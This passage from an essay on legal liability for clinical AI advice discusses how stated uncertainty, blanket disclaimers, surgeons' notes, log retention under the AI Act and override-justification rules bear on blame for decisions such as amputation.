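If the assistant had written "amputation and waiting are close, and I have no information about the warmth of the foot", a surgeon who chose to wait would not be contradicting it. The mock jurors' response to error rates suggests such a statement might reduce unfair blame, though nobody has tested this with treatment advice. A developer usually can't give an error rate for recommendations to amputate, so the record would instead have to show how many similar patients the advice was based on and what the assistant did not know.

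A developer could also misuse stated doubt by adding "this may be incorrect, use your own judgement" to every reply and then blaming the clinician for any mistake. A court could compare the reply with others in the log. If they all carry the same warning, the warning gave the clinician no information about this patient.

The surgeon's own note matters as much. "Foot warm, pulse present, recheck in two hours" gives the kind of reason Berz thinks a court should expect. A note written before the outcome is more credible than an explanation prepared for a trial. Berz adds that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had never measured noise as the law required, so the court viewed a worker's evidence of hearing damage more favourably.

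Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, hospitals will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for these decisions, because some patients with brain injuries regain independence only after a year or more, and a patient in England usually has three years to bring a claim. Hospitals should keep the logs for as long as they keep the rest of the medical record.

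Hospitals should also be careful about when they require a written reason, because this requirement may have discouraged the health workers in Nigeria from reporting AI errors. If a surgeon must justify an override but can accept the advice with one click, accepting becomes easier as well as legally safer. For an amputation or the withdrawal of life support, the hospital should require a reason whether the clinician accepts or overrides the advice.
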